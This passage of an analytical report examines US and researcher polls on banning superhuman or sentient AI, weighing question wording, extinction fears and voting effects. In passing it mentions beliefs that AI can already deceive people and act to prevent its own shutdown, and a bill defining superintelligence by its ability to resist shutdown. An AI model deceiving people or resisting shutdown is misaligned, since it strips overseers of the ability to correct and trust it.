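| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Positions that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

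The institute's headline figure of 64% is the sum of the first two rows for superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also reports this split. The 64% is close to the 62.9% who supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in the AIMS supplement. The AIMS statement had no conditional option, so many who agreed with it may also have wanted a ban only until the technology was safe.

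Bryson Gillette calls the 64% "not bought in", which echoes the statement's second condition. By this measure, the public is far from strong buy-in. But the two conditions are linked, because 34% of respondents said they would accept superhuman AI once it was confirmed to be safe. If scientists reached a consensus that it was safe and these people believed it, at least half the public (34% plus 16%) would accept development.

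Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made the bolder claim in the press release that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently got this figure by subtracting from 100% the 5% who want companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The remaining 95% include about 11% who would leave it to normal business processes, and everyone with an ambiguous position or no opinion.

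Answers about specific policies also need careful interpretation. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, although companies cannot develop a technology slowly while pausing it. These people probably wanted more caution and didn't mind which policy provided it. Among those who knew least about AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development.

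### Extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI

Two-thirds of respondents (66%) called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23% called it a bad reason. Most of the 23% may have meant that extinction won't happen, since it is unlikely that almost a quarter of Americans are indifferent to it. Some may also have misread the scale. Respondents who called extinction a good reason don't necessarily expect it, since a 1% chance could be reason enough.

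The institute lists extinction among the top reasons people gave, but all six listed risks scored between 61% and 66%, so extinction hardly stood out from loss of control or concentration of power.

Bryson Gillette did not report how people who worried about extinction answered the question on development. The closest available breakdown is by knowledge of AI. The firm asked about 16 things AI might be able to do and sorted people by how many they judged correctly.

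| Share of each group | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Concentration of power is a good reason | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Never develop superhuman AI, or only once it is safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Never develop expert-level AI, or only once it is safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |

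Groups that were more worried about extinction were also more opposed to superhuman AI. But the gap in opposition was just as large for expert-level AI, even though extinction was not among the risks that respondents rated for that technology. Worry about loss of control and concentrated power followed the same pattern, so extinction may again be only one part of a general worry about AI.

The score partly measures alarm. To get full marks, a respondent had to know that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe this about current AI would naturally be more worried about future AI, whatever else they know.

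The table also contains very little information about individuals. If worry about extinction were unrelated to opposition to superhuman AI within each of the three groups, the differences between the groups would produce a correlation of only about 0.03 across all respondents. The true correlation could be far higher, but measuring it would require the individual answers.

### Fear for human survival in 2026

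Concern was much more common a year later. In late September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Earlier that month, a Politico poll had found that most Americans think AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put the figure at 63%.

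In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, only 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. The increase is probably real, but wording must account for some of it, because it is easier to worry about something that "could potentially threaten" survival than about something that ends the human race. YouGov also found higher concern in 2023 than in 2025, so fear of extinction has not risen steadily.

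Quinnipiac also offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% of Americans chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. At least 43% were concerned about human survival but did not want to stop, since 73% were concerned and only 30% chose stopping. At least 8% were *very* concerned and still preferred a milder option.

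This may be partly because many people fear other people more than they fear machines. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Someone who expects a terrorist or a hostile government to misuse AI has little reason to care whether the AI can feel, since banning sentient AI would not remove that danger, while banning the most capable systems might.

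### How the alternatives affect support for a ban

Other polls in September 2026 seem to conflict on whether Americans want to halt AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But in a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, more than two-thirds agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, and to ban superintelligence completely.

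The description of the bill helps explain the high support. Common Dreams reports that the bill defines superintelligent AI partly by its ability to resist human attempts to shut it down, so supporters were rejecting a machine that was uncontrollable by definition. The proposal also combined the ban with a temporary pause, so someone who cared about only one of them could have supported both. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

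Majorities are larger when pollsters ask people to choose between safety and progress. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said that safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% said the opposite, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people object to caution itself, so these questions are a poor guide to whether they would support a ban.

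Most people in one poll supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons even after hearing arguments against it. In summer 2025, University of Maryland researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing with the strongest arguments on each side. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of these weapons, down from 81% in 2024. Support for banning superintelligence would be harder to sustain, because superintelligence, unlike a weapon, could offer benefits such as cures for disease.

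### A different survey on banning AI with feelings

Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, whether through perceiving or feeling. This definition is broader than that of sentience in AIMS because, like Metzinger's moratorium, it covers machines that perceive the world without enjoying or disliking anything.

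Each respondent saw seven of 14 statements about such systems, chosen at random. The table gives the shares who agreed and disagreed, leaving out neutral answers and "I don't know".

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | 41% / 31% | 17% / 59% |
| Governments should discourage it | 41% / 27% | 24% / 55% |
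| Governments should ban it | 31% / 41% | 15% / 66% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% / 17% | 41% / 40% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% / 14% | 46% / 25% |
| It would be able to behave more morally towards humanity | 38% / 24% | 31% / 34% |

The team points out that a ban did not get majority support, in contrast to AIMS. Some of the difference comes from the answer options, since AIMS has no neutral option and leaves out people without an opinion. Counting only people who took a side makes the surveys easier to compare. In Dreksler's survey, support for a government ban then rises to

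31 / (31 + 41) ≈ 43%.

That is still well below the 57% support for the AIMS ban on Prolific, the platform both teams used in 2024. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since about 276 people took a side on Dreksler's statement, which gives a margin of error of six points.

The same calculation for the statement that developers should never build such AI gives 57%, which matches the AIMS figure. In both surveys, then, most people with a view object to creating sentient AI. The results differ on whether the government should forbid it. The AIMS statement calls for a "global ban" without mentioning governments, and some respondents may agree with it only to express disapproval. Dreksler's respondents could express disapproval without supporting a ban, because many of the other statements proposed milder measures.

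Another question, similar to the AIMS statement on subservience, was whether an AI with subjective experience should be free to act without being under the control of others. 33% of the public agreed and 51% disagreed. Among people who took a side, 61% opposed this freedom, compared with 80% who supported subservience in AIMS. The difference may be because some people want ordinary software to obey but hesitate to say the same about a machine that feels.

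However, 77% thought such an AI should be accountable for its actions. Many people would apparently hold a sentient AI responsible for what it does while denying it the freedom to choose. Bryson takes the opposite position, that responsibility should stay with the humans who build and use robots.

The researchers couldn't tell whether support for restrictions came from concern for humans, concern for AI or general caution.

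### Do people keep intelligence and feeling apart?

Answers to one set of questions in the same survey suggest that they do, at least for some abilities. Dreksler and colleagues asked which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience.

| Task | Public: requires subjective experience | AI researchers: requires subjective experience |
|---|---|---|
| Serving as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
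| Acting as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Writing a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Running a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
| Developing a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Accumulating vast wealth | 20% | 10% |

The public tends to connect feeling with work that involves understanding people. Most respondents thought an AI could get rich, influence an election or make scientific discoveries without feeling anything, and these are the abilities that would make an AI dangerous on a large scale. A person with these views has good reason to think a ban on sentience would not prevent extinction.

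But 59% of the public also thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it. They may believe that feelings would give a machine motives, such as resentment or a wish to survive, but that its abilities come from something else. If so, the belief that AI may cause extinction could predict support for both bans about equally, even among people who clearly distinguish intelligence from sentience. Equally strong correlations would therefore not show that people confuse the two, although a weaker correlation with support for the sentience ban would show that they distinguish them.

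### No survey yet compares the two bans

Of the main surveys, only the 2023 AIMS supplement has the same people's answers about extinction, a ban on more capable AI and a ban on sentient AI. Researchers need all three to compare directly how belief about extinction relates to support for each ban.

| Survey | Question about danger | Restriction on more capable AI | Ban on sentient AI | Published evidence on the link |
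|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS supplement, 2023 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | Ban on smarter-than-human AI | Yes | Averages of several dangers and several bans |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | AI with subjective experience is more dangerous | None | Yes, for subjective experience | Separate totals |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Extinction is a good reason not to develop it | Never, or only once it is safe | None | Breakdown by knowledge of AI |
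| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | AI could threaten human survival | Stop or slow down | None | Separate totals |

Nobody yet knows whether belief in extinction predicts support for banning capable AI more strongly than it predicts support for banning sentient AI. The sentience ban had more support in the supplement, but the belief could still be more strongly correlated with support for the ban on capable AI. The sentience ban could be more popular because it also attracts people who do not expect extinction, which would weaken its correlation with the belief.

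The supplement's sample is large enough to show whether extinction belief correlates more strongly with support for one ban than for the other. The 2025 regression study implies that extinction belief correlates with support for each ban at about 0.46 on average, and that support for the two bans correlates at 0.56. If those averages hold, a sample equivalent to 1,082 unweighted respondents would give a margin of error of about 0.05 for the difference between extinction belief's correlations with the two bans. A difference between 0.50 and 0.40 would be easy to detect.

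### Evidence from outside the United States

The superintelligence polls described above and the AIMS surveys all cover Americans. The AI researchers in Dreksler's survey were more international, with 45% living in North America, 33% in Europe and 18% in Asia. Their opposition to a ban on AI with subjective experience therefore reflects expert opinion from several regions. Only 6% of invited researchers took part, and most of those who did were academics. Their answers don't show whether the public in Germany or Japan would support either ban.

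Opinion outside the United States matters because the AIMS statement proposes a global ban, which American support would not be enough to establish. People in countries with different religious traditions or stories about robots might see sentient machines differently.

### Would voters choose a candidate over it?

People who want a ban may still vote based on prices or health care. Bryson Gillette did not ask respondents to rank AI against other issues, so its poll does not show how much a ban matters to them. A majority said they were concerned about the long-term effects of AI on society, but only about half had often thought about them.

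An issue also needs to divide the candidates before it can decide many votes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults in which 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI cannot express their fear of it by voting for one over the other.

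This may be changing. In the same survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, conservatives had supported bans slightly more than liberals did, and a survey in October 2025 by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough. Large majorities in both parties still wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, so candidates could appeal to both sides.

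The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) found that 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about the risks of AI, while 19% were more excited about its potential. The institute campaigns for AI safety. This comparison does not measure how much AI matters to voters relative to other issues.

Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, in a discussion for The Argument, think the danger will remain theoretical to voters until AI affects their own lives. They note that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. By this reasoning, support for a ban on superintelligence might start to decide votes after a serious accident. Support for a ban on sentient AI would need a different kind of event, because a machine's suffering would not put voters out of work and they might be unable to see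 it.
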